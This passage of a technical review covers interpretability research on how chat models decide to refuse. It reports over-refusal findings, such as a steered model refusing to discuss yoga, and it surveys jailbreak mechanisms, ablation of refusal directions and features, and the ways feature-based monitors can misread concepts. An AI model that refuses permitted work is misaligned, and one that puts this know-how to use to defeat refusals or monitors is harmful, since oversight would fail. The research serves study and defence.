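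Steering gave similar results for those standard pairs. Wieciech and colleagues pushed each feature of a pair in turn and compared the changes in next-token probabilities. The two changes tended to go the same way, much as they did for pushes back and forth along random directions, though they should have been opposite if the pair formed one axis. Pushing a single signed feature up and down usually had opposite effects. Opposite vectors are therefore weak evidence that the model contrasts the concepts two features represent.

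Opposite directions can also leave a monitor reading the wrong feature. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network on artificial data, so the true features were known, and then trained dictionaries on its activations. Researchers often match a dictionary feature to a concept by the cosine between their directions, ignoring its sign. This can match a concept to a feature that points the opposite way and activates for the opposite concept. In five opposite pairs, Bal found matched features that never activated when the concept was present. Ablating them had no effect, but steering with them changed the concept strongly and specifically. A monitor on such a feature would read zero when the concept was present, even if nothing suppressed the feature.

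### Exclusion created by the dictionary

Dictionaries often split one concept into several features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. No two of these activate on the same token. If the model uses a single punctuation feature, the exclusion exists only in the dictionary.

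The pressure comes from training. A common training objective adds a penalty proportional to the total activation:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) describes this penalty as creating explicit competition between features. Suppose two dictionary features point in the same direction, and reconstructing an input takes 5 units of activation. They can split it 5 and 0, 3 and 2, or any other way that adds up to 5. When one supplies more, the other supplies less, so their activations can correlate negatively over inputs of similar strength. If the penalty instead counts active features, using one incurs a smaller penalty than using both. This can happen without either feature influencing the other in the language model.

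In dictionaries that keep only the $K$ largest responses, a feature is also excluded whenever $K$ others respond more strongly. Bal deliberately examined a poorly trained dictionary of this kind and found that 17 of 22 matched features never activated when their concept was present, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained one. Competition for the $K$ places explained part of the difference.

#### Absorption

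A more misleading case arises when one concept implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so a dictionary with a feature for each would need both to represent a pig. As *SAEBench* (2025) describes, training favours using fewer features at once, so the dictionary learns one feature for pigs and another for mammals except pigs. This is called feature absorption.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, produced this kind of exclusion with four artificial features. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs. Feature 1 was active on 5%, always together with feature 0. The dictionary learned one unit that activated for feature 0 without feature 1, and another that activated for feature 1 and carried the directions of both features. These two units exclude each other, so at these rates their on-off states have a correlation of −0.11, although the original features have a correlation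 of +0.40.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model. One dictionary feature responded to most tokens beginning with S but not to "short", where a feature for that word activated instead and carried the first-letter information. The "short" feature pointed only weakly in the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active as the general feature usually was, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Ablating the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but ablation had little effect when the researchers first removed the feature's "starts with S" component.

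Absorption can look much like suppression in a breakdown of a feature's input. For the general feature to stay inactive on "short", its encoder has to give a negative weight to that word's direction. The breakdown would then show positive input from the letter S and negative input from the word, as it would for a suppressed feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model dictionaries they tested. They warn that it matters most when someone relies on a feature to track behaviour such as deception.

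#### Negative components

A dictionary can also give features opposing vectors even when the model's own vectors for them are not opposed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data from five features at right angles, with an average of two active per input. One feature correlated negatively with the other four. They started a dictionary at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active features per input. Training moved it away from that solution, and the units for the other four features each acquired a negative component of the negatively correlated one. In a larger test with the same kind of restriction, training favored the incorrect dictionary because its squared error was lower (2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one).

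They found similar patterns in dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and concluded that most commonly used dictionaries allow too few active features. A negative cosine between two dictionary vectors may therefore reflect only that two topics seldom occur together.

### The feature rivalry study

*Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) proposed that features compete when a model is uncertain, and that negative correlations reveal this competition. The study used instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 16,384 features at every second layer from 0 to 24.

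The questions came from PopQA, a collection of short factual questions. Harshavardhan sampled 20 answers to each and measured how much their first words varied:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 20} \sum_w p(w) \log p(w)$$

Here $p(w)$ is the share of answers that begin with word $w$. $H$ is 0 if all answers begin with the same word and 1 if each begins with a different word. The study compared 200 questions it called ambiguous ($H$ above 0.7) with 200 it called unambiguous ($H$ below 0.5).

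At each layer, Harshavardhan recorded feature activations at the last token of the prompt, kept up to 300 features that were active enough on average, and computed the correlation between every pair. The rivalry score was the 5th percentile of these correlations, so a more negative score means stronger rivalry. Ambiguous questions had stronger rivalry at most layers, but the difference was statistically significant at only two, layer 0 ($p = 5.3 \times 10^{-26}$) and layer 12 ($p = 5.8 \times 10^{-5}$).

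These correlations have several possible explanations besides competition. PopQA covers many types of entity, and the two groups of questions may contain different mixes of them. Uncertain questions might also activate some features more often, which can make correlations more negative even without competition. The very small p-values also warrant some caution. The 300 features form 44,850 pairs, but these pairs share features and all come from the same 200 prompts, so they are far from independent.

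The result at layer 0 is particularly hard to explain by suppression. Features in the same layer cannot affect each other within a forward pass, so a correlation between them could at most result from competition in earlier layers, and there are no layers before layer 0. Harshavardhan says the effect is present before any attention or feed-forward processing. At that point, however, the vector for the last token would contain no information about the rest of the question.

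A second experiment tested whether rival features affect the output. For each of 20 strongly rival pairs, Harshavardhan took the difference between the two decoder vectors, scaled it to length 1 and added a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model answered 50 ambiguous questions. At the lowest strength, this changed 20% of the answers, compared with 14% for a random direction. The rival direction changed more answers than the random one in 15 of the 20 pairs at this strength and in 14 at double the strength. Its advantage weakened at four times the strength.

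This intervention does not test whether the two features compete, because Harshavardhan recorded whether the answer changed but did not check whether strengthening one feature made the other less active. The steering took place at layer 10, which was not one of the two layers with a significant difference. The baseline was also weak because it used a single direction, the average of ten random ones, whereas decoder vectors point in directions along which the model's activations vary. Steering with the difference between two unrelated features might have changed just as many answers. Comparing rival pairs with uncorrelated pairs would have tested whether rivalry mattered.

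The last experiment tested whether rivalry predicts if an answer is correct. A correlation needs many prompts, so the study instead scored each prompt by the 5th percentile of the cosines between the decoder vectors of its 50 most active features at layer 10. Across the 400 questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.689, meaning that a random correct answer scored better than a random incorrect one about 69% of the time. The probability that the model gave to its most likely next token was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.808.

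The score carries some information about correctness, but it measures the geometry of features that are active together, so a feature that another had completely suppressed would not be among the 50. Negative cosines can also come from how the dictionary was trained. Harshavardhan acknowledges that the score is only a proxy for the correlations in the first experiment. The study shows that some statistics of dictionary features vary with uncertainty, but it gives little evidence that the features suppress one another.

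### Tests that separate the causes

Three kinds of test can narrow down why two features exclude each other. The table shows the result each cause should produce in a simple case. In the "Remove the active feature" test, the researcher removes that feature's contribution from the residual stream and checks the other feature.

| Cause | Input that calls for both | Remove the active feature | Retrain the dictionary |
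|---|---|---|---|
| Separate inputs | Both activate | Other feature unchanged | Exclusion remains in ordinary text |
| Shared direction | Both read low if equally strong | Other feature can rise at once, in the same layer | Exclusion remains; a signed dictionary may merge the pair |
| Divided concept | Features share or alternate | Other feature stays low | Concept may divide differently |
| Absorption | Only the specific feature activates | General feature stays silent | Gap may move or remain |
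| Suppression | Suppressed feature reads low | Suppressed feature rises in a later layer | Effect remains |

The simplest test uses inputs that call for both concepts. If the features in the earlier example failed to activate together only because of the choice of topics, a story about Harry Potter in French verse should activate both. The researcher first has to confirm that each part of the input activates its own feature when it appears alone. If both features activate on the combined text, neither completely suppresses the other, although one may still weaken the other. If one does not activate, the other causes remain possible.

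Retraining a dictionary can reveal exclusions that depend on that particular dictionary, but the result is easy to misread. Wieciech and colleagues note that dictionaries trained on the same data from different starting points can learn substantially different features, so a pair may disappear because the second dictionary describes the same activations in another way. An exclusion that survives could still be absorption, since Chanin and colleagues found that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity was not enough to prevent it. A linear probe trained on labelled examples is a better check. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments, the probe for words beginning with S could recognise tokens on which the dictionary feature did not activate.

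Of the three, only intervention tests influence directly. A researcher would strengthen feature A at one layer and measure feature B at later layers, on prompts where B is normally active, and then ablate A on prompts where both would be expected to be active. As a control, the researcher would make changes of the same size along the vectors of unrelated features, to measure how much B falls under any disturbance. If B falls more than it does in the control when A is strengthened, and recovers when A is ablated, A suppresses B. Comparing the vectors of A and B within one layer would show whether the effect could come from a shared direction. A test of mutual suppression would also need the reverse experiment, which intervenes on features for B's concept in earlier layers and measures features for A's concept in later ones.

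## Refusal and compliance

Two mechanisms could determine whether a chat model refuses or complies. Refusal and compliance could have separate features that suppress each other until one set dominates, or the model could comply by default and refuse only when a refusal signal is strong enough. If the features suppress each other, a low refusal reading could hide strong input towards refusal. If compliance is the default, a low reading more often means that little in the prompt called for refusal. Most published evidence fits compliance by default better, although refusal and compliance do seem to compete once the model has started writing.

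### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens that a chat template adds after the user's text. At every layer and every one of these positions, they subtracted the average harmless vector from the average harmful one:

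$$r = \text{mean}_{\text{harmful}}(x) - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}(x)$$

From these candidates they kept the one vector that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. To ablate it, they removed its component from the residual stream at every layer and token, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot x)$$

Ablating the direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

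Ablating the refusal direction produced compliance without any added compliance signal, which suggests that these models comply by default. But the experiment doesn't rule out competition between refusal and compliance. The direction is a difference between two averages, so it could run from a compliance concept at one end to a refusal concept at the other, like the shared directions described earlier. A compliance feature elsewhere in the model could also suppress the features that write to the refusal direction.

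Lindsey and colleagues later traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku processed 200 harmful prompts and found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals, which fell into several loose groups. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes features shared across categories of refusal from features specific to one category.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

The models refused most of the harmful prompts in the 2024 study, so the direction could have represented harm, refusal or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens,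 grouped by whether the model refused.

Steering a harmless instruction along a direction from either position made models refuse it. To find out what each direction represents, Zhao and colleagues also asked the models whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. Steering along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", so a model can refuse a request while still classifying it as harmless.

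Jailbreak prompts had a low refusal signal overall, but for some the harm signal stayed high. A detector based on the harm signal correctly classified 75% of persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some jailbreaks directly suppress refusal, because their activations lie closer to those of accepted prompts. This shows that the refusal signal is lower, but not what lowered it.

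### Three jailbreaks on one plane

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the harm and refusal directions to compare kinds of jailbreak. It mainly studies Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and extracts the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. As in the earlier work, the harm direction comes from the last token of the instruction and the refusal direction from a template token after the instruction.

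The two directions differ more in some layers than in others. In Llama, which has 32 layers, their cosine similarity is highest around layer 12 and drops through layers 20 to 28. In those late layers, a prompt can score high on one direction and low on the other. In Qwen, the cosine similarity stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network and rises at layer 28, with no peak in the middle layers.

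Chua and colleagues also extracted directions from the model's responses. They averaged the residual stream over the first 32 response tokens for three kinds of text: refusals, harmful answers and answers to benign prompts. The model would normally have refused to write the harmful answers, so they obtained them by ablating the refusal direction. The new directions, before scaling to length 1, are

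$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} = \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

They then placed successful jailbreaks on a plane with harm on one axis and refusal on the other. At layer 27 of Llama, the positions were as follows:

| Input | Harm, before the response | Refusal, before the response | Both, during the response |
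|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request | High | High | High |
| Persona framing | High | Low | High |
| Semantic rewriting | Negative | High | High |
| Code obfuscation | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Benign request | Low | Low | Low |

Under persona framing, which asks the model to play a character without restrictions, the harm signal is present but the refusal signal is missing. Suppression could produce this pattern, but so could an attack that interrupts the path from harm to refusal, leaving refusal with less input.

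Semantic rewriting is harder to reconcile with suppression. It paraphrases a harmful request to resemble an educational or safety-minded one. The harm reading on these prompts is negative at nearly all layers, including layers 0 to 4, where the model has done little processing, so the low reading there probably reflects the wording itself. The refusal direction is active on these prompts, but the model still complies, so a high reading on that direction does not guarantee a refusal. Other signals may outweigh the refusal signal, or it may be too weak to change the response.

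The pattern is less clear in Qwen. Persona framing and semantic rewriting have moderate to high readings on both axes, and persona framing is the closer of the two to openly harmful requests. Code-obfuscated prompts overlap with benign ones in both models.

#### Harm recognition during the response

The harm signal returns once the model starts answering. Responses to persona framing and semantic rewriting have harm readings like those for openly harmful requests, even though the rewritten prompts had negative readings before the response. Code obfuscation produces a weaker signal that is still distinct from that of benign text. A monitor that reads only the prompt would therefore miss evidence that appears a few tokens later.

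The refusal reading also rises during these responses, which Chua and colleagues interpret as a refusal signal that arrives too late to change the response. The rise is puzzling because they built the response-side refusal direction to separate refusals from harmful answers, and a successful jailbreak produces a harmful answer. The direction may partly measure something else. They also measured each kind of input at the token where its reading peaked, which favours high values. In a separate profile across layers, Llama's responses to code obfuscation had negative refusal readings from layer 24 onwards.

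Chua and colleagues describe all three attacks as suppressing one or both directions, meaning that the projection is lower than for an openly harmful request. They did not look for a component that lowers it, or ablate one to see whether refusal recovered.

#### Training the two signals together

If harm and refusal come apart in jailbreaks, training a model to activate both on every harmful request might close the gap. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the models with a loss based on $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$, the cosines between the activations and the two directions:

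$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

With $m$ set to 0.5, the loss on a harmful prompt is zero only when both cosines reach 0.5. The same terms apply to the response-side directions. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

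A language model then judged the responses to jailbreaks. The attack scores below run from 0, where the tested model always declines, to 1, where it always fulfils the harmful request. The last row gives the share of harmless requests it refused on XSTest, a test of excessive caution.

| | Llama 8B before | Llama 8B after | Qwen 7B before | Qwen 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic rewriting | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
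| Persuasion | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| Code obfuscation | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Mean of four attack types | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.109 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.026 |

General ability barely changed. After training, prompts that used persona framing or semantic rewriting moved into the region of openly harmful requests, while prompts that used code obfuscation stayed with benign ones. The method amplifies a signal the model already has, and code-obfuscated prompts produce little of that signal. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the mean attack score fell from 0.618 to 0.064, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 7.4% on a second test of excessive caution. On the same test, refusals rose from 2.7% to 14.8% in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

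Part of the gain comes from ordinary refusal training. On three of the attack types, the two further terms alone lowered Llama's mean score from 0.492 to 0.233, and adding the terms for the two directions lowered it to 0.120. The direction terms therefore account for about 30% of the improvement in Llama and about half in Qwen. The attackers did not adapt to the defence, and someone with access to the weights could undo it with about 160 harmful training examples.

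These results show that a model can learn to produce a refusal signal on prompts where it was missing. Training could have done this by adding input that activates the signal or by weakening a feature that suppresses it, and Chua and colleagues did not distinguish between the two.

### Harm features that drive refusal

Sparse autoencoders allow a closer look at which features affect which others. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took the ten features in each layer most closely aligned with the refusal direction, estimated how much each one affected the first word of the reply, and kept the 20 with the largest effect. They did this for each of seven categories of harm. They classed the features that appeared in every category as refusal features (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama)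 and the rest as harm features.

To test the link between the harm and refusal features, Yeo and colleagues set the harm features to −3 times their usual activation. Activity in the refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they did the same to random features. The probability that the reply would begin with "I", as most refusals do, also fell.

The paper calls these percentages a suppression rate, but they reflect a loss of input. Harm features activate refusal features, so weakening the first also weakens the second. The percentages may also overstate the harm features' normal influence, because a feature's activation cannot ordinarily go below zero.

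Yeo and colleagues then compared harmful requests disguised as harmless ones with plainly worded versions of the same requests that the model had refused. The table shows how much lower the activations were for the disguised versions:

| | Refusal features | Harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, jailbreak succeeded | 73% lower | 49% lower |
| Gemma, jailbreak failed | 18% lower | 30% lower |
| Llama, jailbreak succeeded | 40% lower | 10% lower |
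| Llama, jailbreak failed | 10% lower | 5% lower |

In Gemma, successful jailbreaks reduced the harm features' activity by about half, which could explain much of the drop in refusal. In Llama, the harm features lost little activity, while the refusal features lost 40%. Suppression would produce such a gap, but so would weaker excitation from features outside the small set that Yeo and colleagues selected, or a change in the information that attention moves to the end of the prompt.

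Jailbreaks that add a suffix help narrow down why refusal fails, because they leave the harmful request unchanged. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the suffix doesn't affect the harm features on the request itself. Yet adding a suffix that framed the request as fiction or satire lowered the activation of refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. Either something at the later tokens suppresses refusal, or attention heads there collect less information from the request.

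Other findings favour attention as the explanation. Arditi and colleagues reported that suffixes found by automated search interfere with how the refusal direction spreads across token positions, and Chua and colleagues cite work that describes successful suffixes as hijacking attention. In one Gemma example from Yeo and colleagues, a framing word sharply reduced the refusal features' activity, and weakening the harm features after that had little further effect. The word may have blocked the harm features' influence on the refusal features, or the refusal features may already have been too weak to fall much further.

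Probes also suggested that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Yeo and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests and tested them on successful jailbreaks. In Llama, a probe on the full activations labelled 97% of the jailbreaks harmful, while a probe on the refusal features labelled only 34% harmful. But a random baseline probe labelled 99% harmful, so the full-activation probe may simply label nearly everything harmful.

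### Refusal features that stay dormant

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest among the work on refusal to finding suppressed features. The study used 861 harmful prompts to search the same two models for features that turn refusal into compliance when ablated together. The final sets contained 110 features for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma. Ablating the features chosen for each prompt made Llama comply on 70% of prompts and Gemma on 33%.

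Prakash and colleagues found that 77 of the Llama features and 1,656 of the Gemma features were inactive on prompts where they were supposed to be critical. Leaving these features out of the ablation reduced the number of prompts on which Llama complied from about 600 to 372, and the number for Gemma from about 280 to 103, even though ablating an inactive feature should change nothing. They attribute the drop to the inactive features switching on and restoring the refusal once the active ones are ablated.

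When only the active features were ablated in Llama, 74% of the dormant features became active on template tokens. This is the result expected if the active features had been suppressing the dormant ones, and it comes from an intervention rather than a comparison of prompts.

About 97% of the reactivated features in Llama activated on the beginning-of-text token, which makes the result less convincing. That token comes before the user's request, so the request cannot influence its activations, and a feature that reactivates there is responding only to the ablation. Yeo and colleagues excluded this token from their analysis because its activations are abnormally large and uninformative. In Gemma, the dormant features activated on a wider range of tokens, with 16% of the activity on the beginning-of-text token.

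It is also unclear whether all of these features concern refusal. In Llama, about 31% have automatic labels related to punctuation and programming syntax. When Prakash and colleagues strengthened the dormant features in Gemma on a question about meditation, the model called meditation potentially harmful, and at higher strengths it refused to answer. Llama did not refuse, though it sometimes repeated the word "no". As a control, Prakash and colleagues ablated random active features, which almost never led to compliance, but they did not measure whether these ablations also activated dormant features.

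The active features were chosen because they support refusal. So even if the reactivation is genuine, the dormant features would be backups that the main refusal features suppress, which is different from compliance suppressing refusal. A monitor that read only a backup could miss a refusal signal, but the model would still refuse.

#### Modelling features in pairs

To find further features involved in refusal, Prakash and colleagues trained a factorization machine, a classifier that takes pairs of features into account. It gives each feature $i$ a weight $w_i$ and a short vector $v_i$, and computes

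$$\hat y = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} (v_i \cdot v_j)\, x_i x_j$$

where $x_i$ is the feature's activation. The last sum is what a linear probe lacks. If $v_i \cdot v_j$ is negative, two features that are active together score lower than their separate weights would suggest. The vectors had 20 numbers each, and the classifier separated harmful from benign prompts with 98% accuracy.

They ranked candidate features by how closely their vectors resembled those of the critical features already found. Adding the best candidates brought the total to 556 features in Llama and 2,702 in Gemma. With these larger sets ablated, Gemma complied slightly less often than before (31%) and Llama clearly less often (57%). When they instead chose features by their weights in a linear probe, Llama complied on only 101 prompts. They took this as evidence that refusal features interact non-linearly.

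The comparison favours the factorization machine, because its ranking started from features already known to be critical, while the probe's ranking did not. The pairwise term is also limited for detecting suppression. The product $x_i x_j$ is zero if either feature is zero, so a fully suppressed feature contributes nothing to any pair. A fitted weight, like a correlation, does not establish causal influence.

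The direct tests of influence mostly found that refusal features increased one another's activity. Ablating the newly added features in Llama switched off 12% of the active features from the original set on average and lowered the activity of the rest by 81%. Ablating the original set also lowered activity in the added features.

### A traced jailbreak in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues traced the features active in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it responded to a jailbreak. The prompt encoded the word "bomb" and asked the model to decode it and explain how to make one. The model decoded the word and began to comply, but after one sentence it declined to give detailed instructions.

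When someone asked the same question openly, the model refused at once. Features for bombs combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which in turn activated features for dangerous requests and then for refusal. In the jailbreak, the model worked out the letters of "bomb" through separate pathways and did not represent the whole word until it had written it. Even then, two features related to harmful requests or refusals reached only about 30% and 10% of the maximum they had reached on the open request. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that attention had failed to combine the bomb with the request for instructions, so the features for making a bomb never activated and the refusal features received too little input.

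To test this, they activated one of the missing "make a bomb" features at the decoded word. This activated the harmful-request features and could make the model refuse immediately. Other features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts had far less effect, raising the probability of refusal from almost nothing to 6% at most.

The test supports low drive but doesn't rule out suppression, because extra drive would also activate a suppressed feature. Lindsey and colleagues did not identify a possible suppressor to ablate. Low drive is still the better explanation because they found a specific missing input and showed that supplying it restored refusal.

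#### Competition in the written response

Once the model had begun its answer, a different competition appeared, between refusing and finishing the sentence. By the time the model wrote that it would explain how to make a bomb, the features for making a bomb had reached about 80% of their level on the open request, consistent with the return of the harm signal that Chua and colleagues found in other models. But the probability of switching to a refusal at that point was only about 5%. The model mostly continued to the end of the sentence, where features for starting a new sentence helped it switch to a refusal.

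When Lindsey and colleagues set the new-sentence features to zero, the model refused directly if they held attention patterns fixed, but kept complying if they let attention change. Attention was therefore the most important influence on whether the model refused, and their graphs could not show it.

A refusal can sustain itself in the same way. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary work on a similar prompt that spelled the word out more openly. The model refused, and it still refused when the researchers changed the request to ask how to detect a bomb. Once it had started refusing, it wrote that it did not give advice about creating explosives. When the researchers strongly inhibited the refusal features, the model correctly described the topic as bomb detection.

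In both cases, the words already written make the model more likely to continue as it began. This is the reciprocal influence through generated text described earlier, and it is the best sign that refusal and compliance compete. The experiments measured changes in the next words and in the features that promote them, but did not establish that a partly written answer suppresses the refusal features themselves. Those features may stay active but have less effect on the next words than the features that promote compliance.

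### Causal suppression or a lower reading

The studies differ in what the researchers changed, and this limits what each can establish about suppression:

| Study | What the researchers changed | Evidence of suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | The refusal direction | None; the direction controls refusal |
| Zhao and colleagues | The harm and refusal directions; for jailbreaks, only the prompt | Lower refusal reading in jailbreaks |
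| Chua and colleagues | The prompt, then the model's training | Lower readings in jailbreaks |
| Yeo and colleagues | Harm features; separately, the prompt | Harm drives refusal; suffixes suggest suppression or competition for attention |
| Prakash and colleagues | Active refusal features | Causal release of dormant features, mostly on an uninformative token in Llama |
| Lindsey and colleagues, jailbreak | A missing input to refusal | None found; low drive explains the result |

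Only the dormant features meet the main requirement for causal suppression, because they became active when researchers removed other features. The known-entity circuit in Claude is a clearer case, but it involves declining for lack of knowledge rather than the harmful requests examined in the jailbreak studies.

To show that compliance suppresses refusal, researchers would have to ablate features that promote compliance during a successful jailbreak and find that refusal features recover. None of these studies did so, although other researchers have directly measured suppression of single safety features (see the next section).

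## A direct test of held-down safety features

Swain and Dutta searched five open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, for single safety features that other features suppress. When they amplified a feature's suppressors on requests the model had refused, the feature became less active and the model complied with some of the requests, 29% at the highest strength. This causal evidence is more direct than any in the refusal studies above. The evidence that ordinary jailbreaks work the same way is weaker, and the features that lost the most activation during jailbreaks remained partly active.

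Three of the models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B-IT, are chat models. The other two, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Swain and Dutta gave each model 86,157 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests. Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, labelled each result as benign, refused or a successful jailbreak. Qwen3-8B refused 37% of the prompts and produced harmful content on 23%. The features came from transcoders with a separate dictionary for each layer. Across all layers, there were 425,984 features for Gemma-2-2B and about 5.9 million for Qwen3-8B.

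### The score

Swain and Dutta rank features by a score they call counterfactual activation potential (CAP). It should be high for a feature that the input pushes towards activity, that other features suppress, and that refusal depends on. Each condition has its own term. For a feature $f$ and a prompt $P$, the first two are

$$\alpha_f(P) = e_f \cdot \bar r(P), \qquad \gamma_f(P) = \sum_s |w_{s \to f}|\, \bar a_s(P)$$

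The encoder alignment $\alpha$ measures how far the residual stream, averaged over the prompt's tokens, points in the direction that feature $f$ reads. The suppression strength $\gamma$ adds up the negative inputs to $f$ from every active feature $s$ whose connection to $f$ is below −0.01, using the average activation of $s$ over the prompt.

The third term, safety criticality, comes from ablation:

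$$SC(f) = \frac{\text{refusals that turn into compliance after ablating } f}{\text{refusals tested}}$$

Swain and Dutta call a feature validated if its $SC$ is above zero. They average $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ over all refused prompts and convert each average to a z-score, its distance in standard deviations from the mean of the model's validated features. The score is then

$$\text{CAP}(f) = z_\alpha(f) \cdot z_\gamma(f) \cdot SC(f)$$

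They multiply the terms because a suppressed safety feature has to meet all three conditions. In a sum, one large value could make up for two small ones.

Take feature 97078 in layer 31 of Qwen3-8B, which they write as L31/F97078. Its alignment is 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, its suppression is 1.08 above, and ablating it turned 53.8% of refusals into compliance:

$$1.25 \times 1.08 \times 0.538 = 0.726$$

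This is the second-highest score in that model.

The product is misleadingly positive when both z-scores are negative. L28/F763 in Gemma-3-4B-IT has below-average alignment (−0.719) and below-average suppression (−0.684). Multiplying these by each other and by its $SC$ of 0.717 gives a score of +0.353, so the feature ranks fifth in its model although it fails two of the three conditions relative to its peers. Both z-scores are negative for 17 of the 30 features in the top tens of Gemma-3-4B-IT, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, but for none of the top ten in Qwen3-8B.

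Encoder alignment has a different problem. It is a net input rather than the drive, so suppression lowers one term of the score as it raises another. Suppose a feature has a drive of 10 and a threshold of 2. Leaving the z-scores aside, the first two terms behave as follows:

| Suppression | Alignment | Feature's reading | Alignment × suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
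| 8 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| 12 | −2 | 0 | −24 |

The product peaks when the feature is still active at half its full strength. In the last row, the product is negative, although the feature would rise to 10 without its suppressors. Swain and Dutta's definition would not count this feature as suppressed, because it requires a positive alignment. Adding $\gamma$ back to $\alpha$ would estimate drive better, because it gives 10 in every row.

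### Finding candidates

Measuring safety criticality is slow. Ablating one feature of Qwen3-8B on up to 100 prompts took about twelve minutes on a high-end processor, so testing all 5.9 million features would take more than 130 years on the same processor. Swain and Dutta therefore filter features by their recorded activations first and ablate only 50 per model.

They keep the 100 most active features on each prompt. For the refused prompts $R$ and the benign prompts $B$, they compute an activation mass, the number of prompts on which a feature was active times its average activation on those prompts:

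$$M_c(f) = N_{f,c}\, \bar a_{f,c}, \qquad \text{EAD}(f) = M_R(f) - M_B(f)$$

They keep a feature if it was active on at least ten refused prompts, the difference (the "expected activation differential") is positive, and its mass on refused prompts is at least 1.5 times its mass on benign ones. They then rank the remaining features by Cohen's $d$ (the gap between a feature's average activations on the two kinds of prompt, divided by its typical variation) and ablate the top 50.

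| Features remaining | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary | about 5.9 million | 425,984 |
| Active on at least one prompt | 35,831 | 2,301 |
| Active on at least ten refused prompts | 3,015 | 149 |
| More mass on refused prompts | 1,670 | 147 |
| Mass ratio of at least 1.5 | 1,080 | 107 |
| Ablated | 50 | 50 |

Simpler filters had failed in early experiments on Gemma-2-2B. Ranking features by frequency of activation selected general-purpose ones, while ranking them by strength selected features that had been active on only one to three refused prompts.

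The second row of the table matters most for hidden computation. More than 99% of each dictionary drops out because the features were never among the most active on any prompt. A safety feature that other features hold down on every prompt would drop out too. The search can therefore find normally active features that a jailbreak weakens, but not features that are always inactive. Ameisen and colleagues suggested searching instead for inactive features that a single ablation would activate, which would cover both kinds.

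Some of the candidates are also probably not safety features. L9/F65 in Gemma-2-2B was included even though it was barely more active on refused prompts than on benign ones (Cohen's $d$ = 0.036). L24/F483 was active on 69% of refused prompts and 41% of benign ones, at nearly the same strength. Swain and Dutta use it as an example of the general-purpose features that a frequency filter picks up, yet it has the highest safety criticality of any feature in their final results for Gemma-2-2B.

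### Ablating single features

For each candidate feature, Swain and Dutta took prompts that the model refused and on which the feature was active, then set the feature to zero from the last token of the prompt onwards.

| Model | Candidates that flipped at least one refusal | Highest share of refusals flipped by one feature |
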